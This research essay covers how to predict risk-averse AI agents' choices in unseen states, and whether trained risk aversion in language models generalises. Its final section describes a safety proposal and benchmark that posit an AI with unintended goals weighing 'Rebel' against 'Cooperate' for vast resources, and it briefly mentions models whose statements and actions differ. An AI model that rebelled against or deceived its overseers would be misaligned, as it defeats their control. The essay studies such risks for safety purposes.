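When a treatment has a loss of 0 if it works and 1 if it fails, a CVaR agent at level α rates it at min(1, p/α), where p is the probability of failure. This rating never falls as p rises, so the agent never prefers the treatment that is more likely to fail, but it may rate two treatments as equally bad. In the drug example, the pro-injection model has the tablet failing 80% of the time and the injection 20%, while the pro-tablet model has the tablet failing 20% of the time and the injection 60%. All four figures are above 10%, so at α = 0.1 the AI rates both treatments at 1 in both models, and its choice depends on how it breaks ties. The treatments also tie in training, where the tablet fails for 60% of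 patients and the injection for 40%, so the AI's past choices don't show which treatment it thinks is better.

An observer who knows that α is at most 0.2 can conclude that the AI never strictly prefers the tablet. In every model that fits the data, the tablet fails for at least 20% of patients on the drug, so at these values of α it gets the worst possible rating. This falls just short of weak predictability, because the injection may be rated equally bad.

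Ruling out an action also takes much better coverage when the agent minimises loss in the tail rather than on average. Suppose that at least a share α of training cases didn't have the value that the intervention imposes. The data then fit a model in which all of those cases end in the worst loss under the intervention. In that model every action gets the worst possible rating, so an observer can't be certain that any action is better than another. At α = 0.1, more than 90% of training cases must already have had the new value before an observer can rule anything out. For an agent that minimises average loss, slightly more than half can be enough. (Both figures assume that the agent sees no context and that its actions don't affect the variable.) In the medical example, the threshold rises from two-thirds to 90%.

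With three possible outcomes, α can also determine which treatment the agent prefers. Suppose a failed tablet costs only 0.5, because the doctors notice in time, while a failed injection still costs 1:

| Situation | Tablet, average | Injection, average | Tablet, CVaR at α = 0.1 | Injection, CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| On the drug, pro-injection model | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
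| On the drug, pro-tablet model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |

In training, the tablet has the lower rating at every α, so the AI's choices there don't reveal its attitude to risk. In the pro-injection model, when patients take the drug, an AI with α above 0.4 switches to the injection and one with α below 0.4 stays with the tablet. An observer who knew the AI's whole model would therefore still need to know α to predict its choice. Knowing that α is 0.1 isn't enough either, because although the AI would then choose the tablet in both of these models, it would choose the injection in another model that fits the same data, in which the injection always works for patients taking the drug.

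So far the AI has acted on a single set of probabilities, but some agents also allow for how little data they have. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated driving task. A short route through three hazardous cells was better on average than a safe detour, but it ended in a crash on about 27% of drives. The agents planned from fixed data that covered the hazardous cells thinly and everything else well. An agent that minimised CVaR under its best estimate of the probabilities was unsafe while the data contained few observations of the hazards, whereas one with the same objective that planned for a set of plausible probabilities was safe throughout. An agent's data and α are therefore not enough to predict what it does in states it has barely seen.

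### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

An observer who can change the agent's environment or goals and see how it responds can learn far more than one who only watches. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains the basic method using an example with two treatments and a hidden variable that determines which one works. The observer sets the variable to 1 for a share q of patients, tells the agent, and raises q until the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent must expect equal losses from both treatments, which gives an equation for one of its beliefs.

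Suppose the hidden variable is a gene. The agent believes that the tablet cures 60% of all patients and that the injection cures every carrier. The observer wants to know what share x of non-carriers the agent thinks the injection cures. If the agent switches to the injection at q = 0.5, then 0.5 + 0.5x = 0.6, so x = 0.2.

The equation assumes that the agent minimises an average. An agent with the same beliefs but an α of 0.35 gives the tablet the worst rating, because the tablet fails for 40% of patients. If the agent keeps to the tablet when the two tie, it switches only once the injection fails for less than 35%, which happens at q = 0.5625. An observer using the equation would conclude that x is about 0.09. At α = 0.1, the agent would switch at q = 0.875 and the equation would have no solution between 0 and 1, so the observer would notice that something was wrong.

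Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turned this method into a theorem. They consider an agent that makes the best decision after every *local intervention*, meaning a change to one variable that is made regardless of the values of the others, and after every random mixture of such changes. Its decisions determine the whole causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect its utility, including variables it can't see. If the agent falls slightly short of the best decision, the observer recovers an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. The observer must know the agent's utility, and the decision must not change the environment variables that the utility depends on. The second condition excludes a robot that moves through a city, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof can work without this condition.

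The theorem holds for almost all environments. One exception is an environment in which a variable changes only the variance of the outcome, which gives an agent that cares about averages no reason to respond to it. In Richens and Everitt's example, a CVaR agent wouldn't respond either, because the variance adds the same risk to every decision. But if the variable affected only one of the available actions, as in a choice between a bridge and a detour of fixed length, the CVaR agent's choice could reveal the variable even though the average-minimising agent's choice would not.

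Passive observation isn't enough, because it almost never determines what an intervention would do. The medical AI's records fit both the pro-injection and the pro-tablet model. Its choice of treatment for patients on the drug would rule out one model, but the observer wanted to predict that choice.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Applied to the robot, their method works like this:

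1. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can flash its left lamp, then cross the bridge 100 times and find it blocked at most k times. Or it can flash its right lamp, cross 100 times and find it blocked more than k times.
2. The lamp that the robot flashes shows which of the two it considers more likely to succeed. The observer needs only this first action, so the robot doesn't have to make the crossings.
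3. The observer repeats the question with different values of k. If the robot thinks the bridge is blocked 5% of the time, it flashes the right lamp for every k up to 4 and the left lamp from 5 onwards. Dividing 5 by 100 gives the probability.

Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where p is the true transition probability and n is the greatest number of steps in a goal. The failure rate δ is the largest proportion by which the agent's chance of achieving any of these goals falls short of the best possible chance. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. By contrast, the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must meet at the very next step gives no information about the probabilities.

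The relative error is largest for rare events, and a tail-minimising agent's choices depend most on these events. With n = 100, a perfect agent and a true probability of 1%, the formula allows an error of 1.4 percentage points. If a blocked bridge delays a robot by an hour, a robot at α = 0.1 should rate the bridge at 6 minutes, the average delay over the worst 10% of cases. An observer using the estimate could put that rating anywhere from 0 to about 14 minutes.

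Long goals let the observer estimate the probability of a block closely despite the flat part of the CVaR rating, as another calculation outside the paper shows. Suppose a failed goal counts as a loss of 1 and the robot uses α = 0.1. It is indifferent between the lamps whenever both options have at least a 10% chance of failure. For 100 crossings and a 5% chance of a block, it is indifferent for every k from 2 to 7, so the observer can only narrow the probability to between about 2% and 8%. For 10,000 crossings, it is indifferent when k is between about 472 and 528, which narrows the range to 4.7% to 5.3%.

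*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random or can't fully see their surroundings, provided that δ is below one half. For agents that don't randomise, the paper also gives simpler questions that lead to faster convergence. One is whether the robot would rather bet on finding the bridge blocked once or on finding it clear s times in a row. A robot that believes there is a 5% chance of a block switches to the first bet at s = 59. These questions work less well on a tail-minimising robot. With the same belief and α = 0.1, it is indifferent from s = 3 onwards, because both bets then fail more than a tenth of the time.

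Richens and colleagues point out that their method also works if the agent is competent only by the standards of its own model, which may be wrong. The observer then recovers what the agent believes, with the same limits on the error. This version of the result is the most useful one for unvisited states. At the depot, the observer could ask the robot about goals that involve turning left or right in the square, and learn what it expects there without sending it. But this works only if the robot accepts such goals and its answers all follow from one model, even for streets it has never driven.

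Even a complete set of transition probabilities may not be enough to predict how the agent would act in a changed environment. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can pursue any goal in its own environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. But it would need that knowledge to predict, for example, the effect of a drug that holds blood pressure at a fixed level, so handling new environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals.

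Both extraction theorems also assume the agent's goal is known, because behaviour alone can't separate a goal from a model. Richens and Everitt's method assumes that each experiment shows the agent's exact policy. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer would need if each showed only a single sampled action.

### Agents that are neither grounded nor optimal

An obvious objection is that real agents don't satisfy these assumptions. Their estimates contain errors, they make planning mistakes, and they may have learned to pursue something other than the loss function. An agent whose learned features work only along its usual paths may have no coherent model of other places at all. Bellot and colleagues reply by relaxing the assumptions one at a time and recalculating the limits for the medical AI:

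| Assumption | Lowest gap, injection over tablet | Lowest gap, tablet over injection |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, minimises average loss | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Approximately grounded, to within 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Pursues a proxy that agrees with 90% of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No assumption | −1 | −1 |

An approximately grounded agent has beliefs within a set total variation distance of the true distribution, which means the probabilities that the two give to any event differ by at most that distance. Bellot and colleagues estimated the new limits by drawing distributions at random and keeping the lowest values they found. Shifting the full 0.1 of probability in the least favourable direction gives slightly lower limits of −0.60 and −0.90.

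The same error matters more when the agent minimises a tail. At α = 0.1, an agent grounded to within 0.1 could believe that a treatment that never fails does so 10% of the time, and would then give that treatment the worst possible rating. The factor of 1/α that magnifies forecast errors also appears in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), in a bound on the losses an agent incurs while learning the transition probabilities.

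The row for the proxy assumes that the AI has its own idea of a patient's health, and that when the real measure shows a treatment has worked, the AI agrees at least 90% of the time. Even if it always agreed, the limit for the injection over the tablet would be only −0.6, because the assumption doesn't cover how the AI scores failures. The AI could agree about every real success and also count some failed tablets as successes.

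To allow for imperfect choices, the observer can rule out an action only when the gap is larger than some threshold λ, instead of zero. All of these changes widen the range of possible behaviour, but knowledge of the real mechanisms can narrow it again. For example, suppose no hidden trait affects both blood pressure and recovery, and the AI knows this. The failure rates of training patients with a pressure of 1 then also apply to patients on the drug, so the AI expects the tablet to fail half the time and the injection never to fail. An AI that minimises its average loss will therefore choose the injection.

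These replies show that predictions can still hold under moderate violations of the assumptions, but the observer needs a source for the 0.1, the 90% or the λ. Training data can provide evidence about errors in training, but not about how well a proxy tracks the real goal in cases that never came up, although Bellot and colleagues' limits don't require the observer to know this. The theorems also assume unlimited data and exclude feedback loops, and they don't use what a language model says it would do, since it might then do something else. The test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* can expose such a mismatch, but only where the observer has both the statements and the choices.

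A similar objection applies to the extraction results, which require an agent competent at a wide range of goals. Richens and colleagues tested agents that did not meet this requirement, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the average error in the recovered probabilities was low and still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

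But an average can hide large errors in particular places. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if an agent isn't optimal and its choices depend only on its current state and goal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for all goals once goals can be arbitrarily long. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. For a certified transition, the probability estimated from the agent's behaviour is provably close to the true one. Where the agent performs badly, the same behaviour can look competent under a wrong model.

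In the experiments, the agents planned with models built from limited experience, which treated all outcomes of an untried action as equally likely. As the goals got longer, the error fell for certified transitions but stayed high for uncertified ones. In a maze with 625 cells, an agent found a key and opened a door almost optimally when both lay on certified transitions. When its task depended on uncertified transitions, it often went in circles.

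Lu and colleagues' certificate requires the observer to know the true probability of the transition, or estimate it well, from a simulator, logs or a separate experiment. For a street the robot has never driven, the observer would first have to find out what happens there. The certificate would then show whether the robot's belief was accurate. If the robot failed the test, the observer still wouldn't know what it believed, because bad planning could cause the same failure as a false belief.

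## What does a trained network do in a state it has never met?

An observer who can run the robot's network can feed in the square's coordinates, or a photograph of the square, before the robot reaches it. The network will return quantiles for a left turn and a right turn, just as it does for the two routes at the fork. The robot will use these quantiles to rank its turns, even though no experience in the square has corrected them. They depend on the weights learned from training on other streets and on the kinds of function the network's architecture can compute.

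### Straight lines and constants

A simple network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function, the activation. A common activation, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With one input and one layer of ReLU units, the network's output is a line with a kink for each unit. Training positions the kinks to fit the data, and the line continues straight beyond the last kink.

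This shows that a ReLU network eventually becomes linear, but not how soon. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the slope along any direction away from the origin settles quickly, coming within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε. The proof covers two-layer networks in an idealised limit of infinite width and tiny training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a linear fit to the outputs outside the training range always explained more than 99% of their variation.

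Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give the example of a ReLU network that learned x² from inputs between −3 and 3. Beyond 3 it continues with a slope of about 6, so at x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36. They also tested GELU, a smoother activation common in language models. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but their network kept rising on both, because fitting x² requires units facing both ways and each group determines the output on its own side. At x = 200 and x = −200, the network gave about 1,100 and 1,180, while x² is 40,000. Only sigmoid units, which flatten out on both sides, made the output level off.

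Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's straight-line extrapolation is correct, given enough data, if the true relationship is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. If the robot has driven at only one time of day, its data don't meet the second condition, and the network may misjudge a night trip even if journey times depend linearly on the hour.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern in networks that process images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards a constant, usually one close to the *optimal constant solution*. This is the output that would minimise the average training loss if the network gave the same output for every input. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data. The pattern appeared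 in eight datasets, with three loss functions and two families of architecture.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through the layers. A trained layer's weights respond mainly to the few combinations of features that matter for the training data. An unfamiliar input produces features that match these combinations only partly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The final output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds, which together gave a value close to the optimal constant. There were exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to mislead the network. The paper doesn't fully explain when the drift occurs.

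Both patterns occur, but Rocha and colleagues argue that they occur in different kinds of network. Outputs grow without limit in networks with few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalisation. They converge in networks that bound their outputs, normalise their layers or take high-dimensional inputs. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) supports the claim about normalisation with a proof for infinitely wide networks. One layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, keeps the expected output within a fixed bound however far the input is from the data. Without it, some training sets make the output grow without limit.

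Ziomek and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on proteins below a certain surface area and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, networks with a normalisation layer explained 50% of the variation in the target, compared with 31% for networks without one. The two did about equally well on proteins of familiar size. The researchers caution that a bounded output may still be wrong, since some trends continue beyond the training data. Their bound also doesn't imply that the output ends up at the optimal constant.

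If a robot steers by a few numbers through a plain network, the network's outputs should therefore extrapolate in straight lines. If it steers by camera through a deep, normalised network, the outputs should drift towards constants. The details still vary between networks with the same architecture and training data. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) started from one trained network and moved through the space of possible weights to three others, all at least 99% accurate on the kind of input used in training. As the input pulses became weaker than in training, two of the three lost accuracy before the original did, but only one did as the pulses became stronger. The observer therefore has to run a particular robot's network to know what it outputs for the square.

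### Five quantiles on a longer street

In a quantile network, each output has its own slope at the edge of the data and continues along its own straight line beyond it. Suppose two robots were trained in different cities. Each robot's network takes only the length of a street and has five outputs, for the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles of the journey time. At α = 0.2, the CVaR is the largest of the five outputs.

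The longest street in either city is 3 km, and both networks give the same outputs for it. In the first city, longer streets are slower but steadier, so the first network's five outputs keep rising past 3 km, by 4, 4, 4, 3 and 1 minutes per kilometre. In the second city, longer streets have worse jams, and the second network's outputs rise by 2, 2, 2, 3 and 8.

| Output (minutes) | Both cities, 3 km | First city, 5 km | First city, 7 km | Second city, 5 km | Second city, 7 km |
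|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 8 | 16 | 24 | 12 | 16 |
| 30% quantile | 9 | 17 | 25 | 13 | 17 |
| 50% quantile | 10 | 18 | 26 | 14 | 18 |
| 70% quantile | 12 | 18 | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| 90% quantile | 20 | 22 | 24 | 36 | 52 |
| Average | 11.8 | 18.2 | 24.6 | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 20 | 22 | 24 or 26 | 36 | 52 |

The city builds a new 5 km street, and the alternative is a 25-minute detour. The two robots' average outputs are almost the same, so a risk-neutral robot from either city would take the new street. At α = 0.2, the robot from the first city would still take it, because its outputs have moved closer together and the largest is 22 minutes. The robot from the second city would take the detour, because its outputs have spread further apart and the largest is 36 minutes.

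At 7 km, the first network's outputs have crossed. Its 90% quantile is 24 minutes and its median is 26, which is impossible for any distribution. The two lines are 10 minutes apart at the edge of the data and converge by 3 minutes per kilometre, so they meet about 3.3 km beyond it. The robot's choice now depends on whether its program sorts the outputs. If it uses the output labelled 90% without sorting, it rates the street at 24 minutes and takes it, even though a true CVaR can't be below the average, which is 24.6. If it sorts the outputs first, it rates the street at 26 and takes the detour.

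Engineers can prevent crossing. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, mention a non-crossing method among those in wide use. But keeping the outputs in order doesn't make the gaps between them right, and the agent needs data to learn those. Cheng and colleagues proved that if a simulator supplies n samples of every action in every state, the error in m learned quantiles shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/n). The result gives no guarantee about a street with no samples.

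If the outputs drift towards constants instead, each output's constant should be its quantile of all the training outcomes pooled together, because that is the single number that minimises its average quantile loss. Suppose 60% of training trips were on streets that always took 10 minutes and 40% were on streets that always took 30. The five outputs are equal for any familiar street, because its travel time never varies. For a very unfamiliar street, they drift to 10, 10, 10, 30 and 30. At α = 0.2 the robot rates that street at 30 minutes and takes the 25-minute detour, while a risk-neutral robot rates it at 18 and drives in.

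Kang and colleagues similarly found that, in networks that output a mean and a variance, the predicted variance rose as the images became stranger. They left Q-learning, the family of methods many quantile agents build on, to later work. They also didn't test the quantile loss, so the pooled quantiles are a prediction.

The same mechanism should have the opposite effect in an implicit quantile network, which takes the quantile level as an extra input. In the design by Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, the network multiplies features of the state by features of the level, entry by entry, and passes the product to the final layers. If the state's features shrink to zero, the product is zero at every level and all the quantiles are equal, so the least familiar street looks perfectly predictable. Two robots with the same α and experience could therefore differ, with one avoiding unfamiliar streets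 and the other detecting no risk in them.

The constants for the other actions matter too. Kang and colleagues trained an agent to label images from ten classes. Restated as losses, its rewards were −1 for a correct label, 4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The optimal constant is 3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, and the agent did abstain more often as they added noise to the images. A standard classifier, trained only to predict the labels, hardly ever abstained.

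The agent's caution depended on training data that included many wrong labels. Suppose the agent had learned instead from the log of a skilled predecessor that labelled only images it recognised and was right 90% of the time. The average loss for labelling would then be −0.5, which is better than abstaining. An agent whose predictions drifted to these constants would guess on the images it understood least.

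### A new state that looks like an old one

Both patterns involve a network that responds to what is different about the new state. Training can remove this response. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, showed how in three small grid worlds:

- In Frozen T-Maze, a green or purple signal at the start tells the agent which of two goals to go to. The trained agent takes an upper path after green and a lower path after purple, so its position is enough to tell it where to go, and it can forget the signal. In the test, ice pushes it from one path to the other.
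- In Key2Door, the agent fetches a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. In the test, it starts near the door without the key.
- In Diversion, the agent always sees its row and column, but its usual path stays in the top row. In the test, a sign forces it into the bottom row.

Suau and colleagues call the problem *policy confounding* because the agent's own policy creates the correlation between position and signal that the network comes to rely on. They compared two standard methods, PPO and DQN, over 10 random seeds. PPO learns only from recent trips under its current policy, while DQN also learns from stored trips made under older policies.

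In all three tasks, PPO's score in the altered version rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on one path. DQN performed optimally in both versions when it stored its last 100,000 steps. When it stored only 10,000, it got worse in the altered version because it had lost the steps from its early exploration. It could still cope with the smaller store if it kept choosing a random action 10% of the time. PPO's score in the altered Frozen T-Maze stopped falling when random actions replaced 20% of its own, but random noise was not enough in Key2Door.

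These tasks are deliberately simple, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often the problem arises in realistic settings. They cite earlier reports from more complex environments, where agents relied on a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to choose their next action. None of the three tasks involves risk aversion, but a quantile network whose outputs no longer depend on the row would give the bottom row the quantiles it learned for the top row, including their narrow spread, with no sign to the observer or the robot that the state is unfamiliar.

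In the original maze, the agent could also reach the positions that the ice forces it into, and it probably passed through many of them while exploring. So a state can be in the training support even though the finished network has lost what it learned there.

### Successes that training leaves out

Some methods for training tail-minimising agents discard experience as soon as they collect it. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly to make actions from good episodes more likely. The usual CVaR version runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst share α of them. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this version can miss the strategy it is meant to find, a problem they call "blindness to success".

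Their example is a maze with a short route and a long one. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short route takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The short route is better on average, but the long one has the better CVaR at α = 0.05. The worst 5% of episodes are nearly always those in which the agent met the guard or never found the target, so an episode in which it happens to take the long route and succeed is among the 95% that the method discards.

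Learning can stop altogether. The method weights each episode in the tail by how much worse it was than the threshold where the tail begins. If more than a share α of episodes end with the same worst result, the threshold equals that result, all the weights are zero and the policy doesn't change. In the maze, as many as 90% of episodes could end this way, with the agent reaching neither the target nor the guard. When a share β of episodes have the worst result, the probability of escaping within n updates of N episodes each is at most

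n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per update, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

Greenberg and colleagues solved this by starting training at α = 1 and gradually lowering α, while sampling difficult conditions more often. Their agent learned to take the long route. They report that distributional agents have similar limitations.

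An observer therefore can't assume that an agent learned from every state in its logs. An agent trained by the usual method may have logged successful trips along the long route, so those states count as visited. But the trips never affected the weights, so the policy there is as untrained as it would be in a state the agent had never seen.

### Randomness in outcomes and ignorance

A return distribution represents randomness in the outcomes, not how sure the agent is of its estimate. Training adjusts each quantile in response to outcomes that occurred, and nothing in the training rule widens the outputs where outcomes are missing. In the first city, the outputs for the new 5 km street span 6 minutes, compared with 12 minutes for the familiar 3 km street. A robot that minimises CVaR may therefore avoid a bridge whose dangers it has learned precisely, yet readily take a street it knows nothing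 about. Lowering α doesn't help if the worst outputs are wrong.

Engineers need a separate measure of an agent's ignorance to make the agent cautious about it. A common one is the disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same data. Where the networks disagree, the data probably didn't determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks of the same design may extrapolate in the same way. If their outputs all approach the same optimal constant, the networks will agree most on the inputs least like the training data.

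Rocha and colleagues report such false confidence in networks trained on part of a wave pattern that follows an exact rule. The data and the correct form of the rule together determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant test points, yet ensembles were confidently wrong about those points. Measures based on distance from the training data also failed, because they assigned the most uncertainty to points whose answers were already determined. Which points the data determine depends on what one assumes about the rule, just as the observer's forecast for the square depended on what links it to other streets.

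### Pessimism on purpose

Errors about unfamiliar actions are especially harmful to an agent that trains offline, on a fixed log, because it can't correct them by trying the actions. If the agent compares many actions, some will look good only because their estimates are wrong, and it will pick those. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, checked the predictions of an earlier risk-averse method on a simulated walking robot. On one dataset, the method predicted an average return of 770,000, while the true average was about 118.

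Their own method penalises actions that are rare in the log. They work with returns and push the quantiles down, so for losses the quantiles go up. In the simplest version, the method computes the quantiles as usual and then adds to each of them

(w/2) × (m − b)/b.

Here b is how often the log contains the action in that state, m is how often a comparison policy would choose it, and w sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the robot took the side street on 5% of the logged days and the detour on 95%, while the comparison policy would choose each half the time. With w = 2, the penalty raises every quantile for the side street by 9 minutes and lowers every quantile for the detour by about half a minute.

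Because the agent doesn't know the side street, every quantile of the travel time it predicts there is 9 minutes higher. The average and the CVaR at every α therefore also rise by 9 minutes, while the spread stays the same.

Ma and colleagues proved that with a large enough penalty the learned quantiles are, with high probability, no more optimistic than the true ones. The proof assumes a finite world in which the agent stores each state separately instead of using a network. It covers only states in the log and requires every action to occur in each of them. It could apply to a rarely taken turn at the fork but not to the square, where the pessimism has to spread by extrapolation, which is uncertain.

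The method can produce caution that was absent from the logged behavior. In one test, a simulated point had to reach a goal near a region that occasionally imposed a large penalty, and the log came from a risk-neutral agent. The new agent, trained at α = 0.1, never entered the region. Its average loss over the worst tenth of trips was 14.7, compared with 49.9 for the agent that made the log, but the new agent's median loss was slightly higher.

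Such an agent's network assigns high losses to unfamiliar actions, which an observer might mistake for a sign that the agent has evidence against them. In the example, 9 minutes of the loss reflect only how rarely the action appears in the log. Someone with the training code could subtract those minutes. Over many updates, though, penalties from later states also feed into the estimates for earlier ones, which makes them harder to separate from the evidence.

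### Is an output with no training behind it a belief?

One test is whether the network's outputs agree with each other. The recursion that trains them implies that the distribution for an action should equal the immediate loss plus the distribution for whatever comes next. Suppose the side street always takes five minutes and leads only to the square. If the outputs at the fork for entering the side street are 15, 20, 25, 30 and 40 minutes, then the outputs for the turn the robot would make at the square should be 10, 15, 20, 25 and 35. If they are all 45, the network's two forecasts of the same trip are inconsistent.

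Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind on averages in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*. Their agents learn a value for each state and a model of what happens next. The test compares the value an agent gives a state directly with the value it gets by simulating one or more steps in its model and reading off the value at the end. In a five-by-five grid, they removed one corner from the training data, and the estimates disagreed more there than in the visited cells. In five video games, the disagreement was low on training levels and higher on new ones. It fell as the agents trained on more levels, and their scores on new levels improved.

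A quantile network without such a model doesn't predict the next state, so the observer has to supply it, for example from a map. The test then checks the network's outputs against the real layout of the streets. Outputs that have drifted to a constant will often fail. Suppose the network predicts 18 minutes remaining at each of three consecutive unfamiliar alleys, and each alley takes five minutes to drive. The prediction should fall by five minutes per alley, but it stays the same. Straight-line extrapolation can pass if the time left depends linearly on the distance left.

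The network's outputs can reasonably be called beliefs. It uses the same operation to compute them for the square as for the fork, as Rocha and colleagues emphasise, and the robot acts on both in the same way. People also have beliefs about streets they have never seen, based on streets they know. Rocha and colleagues hold that a model generalises only if it computes the same structure as the process behind the data. That would be too strict a standard for belief, since beliefs can be approximate or false. The networks that Ziomek and colleagues tested on unusually large proteins were far from exact but still captured half the variation.

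On the other hand, the number for the square may depend on the activation function, a normalisation layer or whether the program sorts its outputs, none of which has anything to do with streets. Changing one of them would then give the robot a different "belief" on the same evidence. Where the outputs contradict each other, no set of transition probabilities satisfies the recursion, so the observer can't describe the robot as holding one consistent view of the world.

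Coherence doesn't show that a belief is accurate. An agent whose model predicts no losses anywhere, and whose values are all zero, is perfectly coherent. Filos and colleagues mention such degenerate solutions and rely on training with real data to avoid them. Some agents also learn their values entirely from their own model's simulations, which pushes the values and the model into agreement whether or not the model is right. But an observer can still use a false belief to predict what the agent will do.

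Whether the network's outputs deserve to be called a belief matters more for some predictions than for others. An observer can predict which way the robot will turn in the square from the outputs there and the rule that ranks them, even if those outputs aren't a belief. Predicting a whole trip requires outputs that are consistent with each other along the route. With the incompatible figures above and a new 42-minute detour, a robot at α = 0.2 would rate the side street at 40 minutes and drive in. Five minutes later, in the square, it would rate the rest of the trip at 45 minutes, and it would turn round if it could still return to the fork and take the detour in less time than that.

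## Does a learned risk attitude carry over to untested choices?

An observer who knew exactly what the robot expects in the square would still need to know its risk attitude to predict its turn. The natural approach is to measure that attitude on observable choices and assume that it applies elsewhere. In 2026 several groups tested this assumption on language models. A researcher can describe any gamble to a language model in words and state the odds, and so can test stakes far beyond any in training.

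Most of these gambles pay dollars. A prize counts as a negative loss, so an agent's bad tail consists of its smallest prizes.

### A utility function that levels off

The experiments grew out of a safety proposal, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). An AI system with goals its developers didn't intend might compare working for a modest payment with rebelling for a chance at enormous resources. If extra resources matter less and less to the system, it can prefer the payment. But nobody can safely offer a real chance of world domination in training, so developers would have to train the system on small gambles and hope that its attitude to risk carries over to huge ones.

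The proposed target is *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA. An agent of this kind maximises the average of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−kw),

where w is its wealth in dollars and k sets how risk-averse it is. (The papers write α for this coefficient. Here α remains the tail level of CVaR.) With k = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $1,000 has 0.99995, and no sum reaches 1. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble X, the sure amount that the agent considers exactly as good, is

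CE = −(1/k) ln E[e^(−kX)].

The agent values a coin flip between $100 and nothing at $38, so it takes the flip over a sure $37 and turns it down for a sure $39.

Because the utility function levels off at 1, the system can prefer a small payment to a gamble on a prize of any size. In Forethought's example, the system thinks rebellion has a 50% chance of success, so the expected utility of rebelling is at most 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate.

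An observer also doesn't need to know how much a CARA agent believes it owns or expects to earn, because adding the same independent gamble to every option never changes the agent's choice. An agent that minimises CVaR over a whole trip is harder to interpret in this respect, because its caution depends on its losses so far.

### From $100 to astronomical sums

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD to measure this carry-over. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on gambles with prizes up to $100, then tested it on gambles with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The model chose between "Cooperate", which gave a higher chance of a smaller prize, and "Rebel", which gave a lower chance of a far larger one.

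| Training method | What it does | "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | about 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked answers that follow the target function | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, with some questions in which the best options tie | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns to prefer the target answer to a rejected one | 52% |
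| Activation steering | A fixed vector shifts the network's internal activity while it runs | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model and in models from Google and Meta. The attitude also partly carried over to gambles over computing time, lives saved and money for a user. Recognising the right answer was much easier than choosing it, and a model trained to score answers ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time. The steering result is the least settled because, in an earlier version of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, steering did poorly on Qwen and Gemma and better on Llama.

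Other work also suggests that a learned risk attitude carries over to untested choices. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that steering also changed risk preferences in tasks quite different from the choices used to derive the steering vectors. According to a summary of *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, models trained to seek risk also took more risk in later financial decisions, especially in areas close to their training data.

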